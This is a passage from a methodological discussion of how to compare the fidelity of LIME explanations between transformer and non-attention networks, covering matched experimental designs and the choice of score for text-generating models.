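| Comparison | Other differences between the networks |
|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues: LSTM and BERT | Depth, size, pretraining and tokenization; both use attention |
| Atanasova and colleagues: CNN, LSTM and BERT | Accuracy, size and pretraining; BERT can't read all of a long review |
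| Guo and colleagues: ResNet, EfficientNet and DeiT | How well each network copes with missing patches |
| Jain and colleagues: ResNet and Vision Transformer | Removal method in the main comparison |
| Leemann and colleagues: BERT, GPT-2 and a network using TF-IDF | Input format, pretraining and accuracy |

A clean test could start with a transformer and a second network that uses another operation instead of attention. Convolution would be suitable because it also moves information between positions but uses the same weights for every text. The two networks should have the same number of layers, a similar number of parameters, the same tokenizer and the same training data. Either both or neither should be pretrained.

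LIME should then use the same units and masks for both networks. Training both on texts with missing words would make it less likely that one handles missing words better than the other. The researchers could measure $R^2$ on new masks to test fidelity, and plant shortcuts to test whether LIME finds the real reasons for a prediction. They would also need several training runs per network, since a difference of five points between networks means little if runs of the same network differ by ten.

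Comparing two-layer and twelve-layer versions of both networks could separate the effect of depth from that of attention. If LIME got worse in both deep networks, depth would be the likely cause. If it got worse only in the deep transformer, the cause would be the combined effect of several attention layers, which the one-layer analysis in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* can't capture.

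Matching the networks' accuracy could make LIME look better than it would in practice. A transformer may be more accurate because it has learned how words combine, and a weighted sum misses these patterns. Stopping its training early to match a weaker network could prevent it from learning them. A planted rule that both networks learn almost perfectly, as in the shortcut experiment, avoids this problem. For natural tasks, the researchers could report results with and without matching accuracy.

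### Models that generate text

Most people now use language models that write an answer instead of choosing a class, so LIME has to turn that answer into a number, such as the probability of the original answer or of one statement in it. Results in the studies discussed earlier varied widely with the task. The largest model tested was Llama-3-70B, and no study included an equally capable model without attention.

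The score that LIME is used to explain can change which part of the prompt seems most important. Suppose a model writes a 100-token answer, and one sentence in the prompt supplies a date. Deleting that sentence lowers the log probability of the date by 5 and doesn't affect the other tokens, so the average per token falls by 0.05. Another sentence asks for a formal tone, and deleting it lowers the log probability of every token by 0.1. LIME would rank the sentence about tone above the one with the date if the score were the average, but below it if the score covered only the date.

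Different wording can also express the same answer. If deleting a comment from a prompt makes a model name a variable "total" instead of "sum", the original code becomes much less likely, although the new program does the same thing. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) criticizes changes in output probability and surrogate weights because they don't reflect what the code means. Running the generated program on test cases would give a more meaningful score, but the model would have to generate a new program for every mask. If the model samples its answers at random, the score can also change between runs with the same mask, which adds noise that a classifier with fixed outputs doesn't have.
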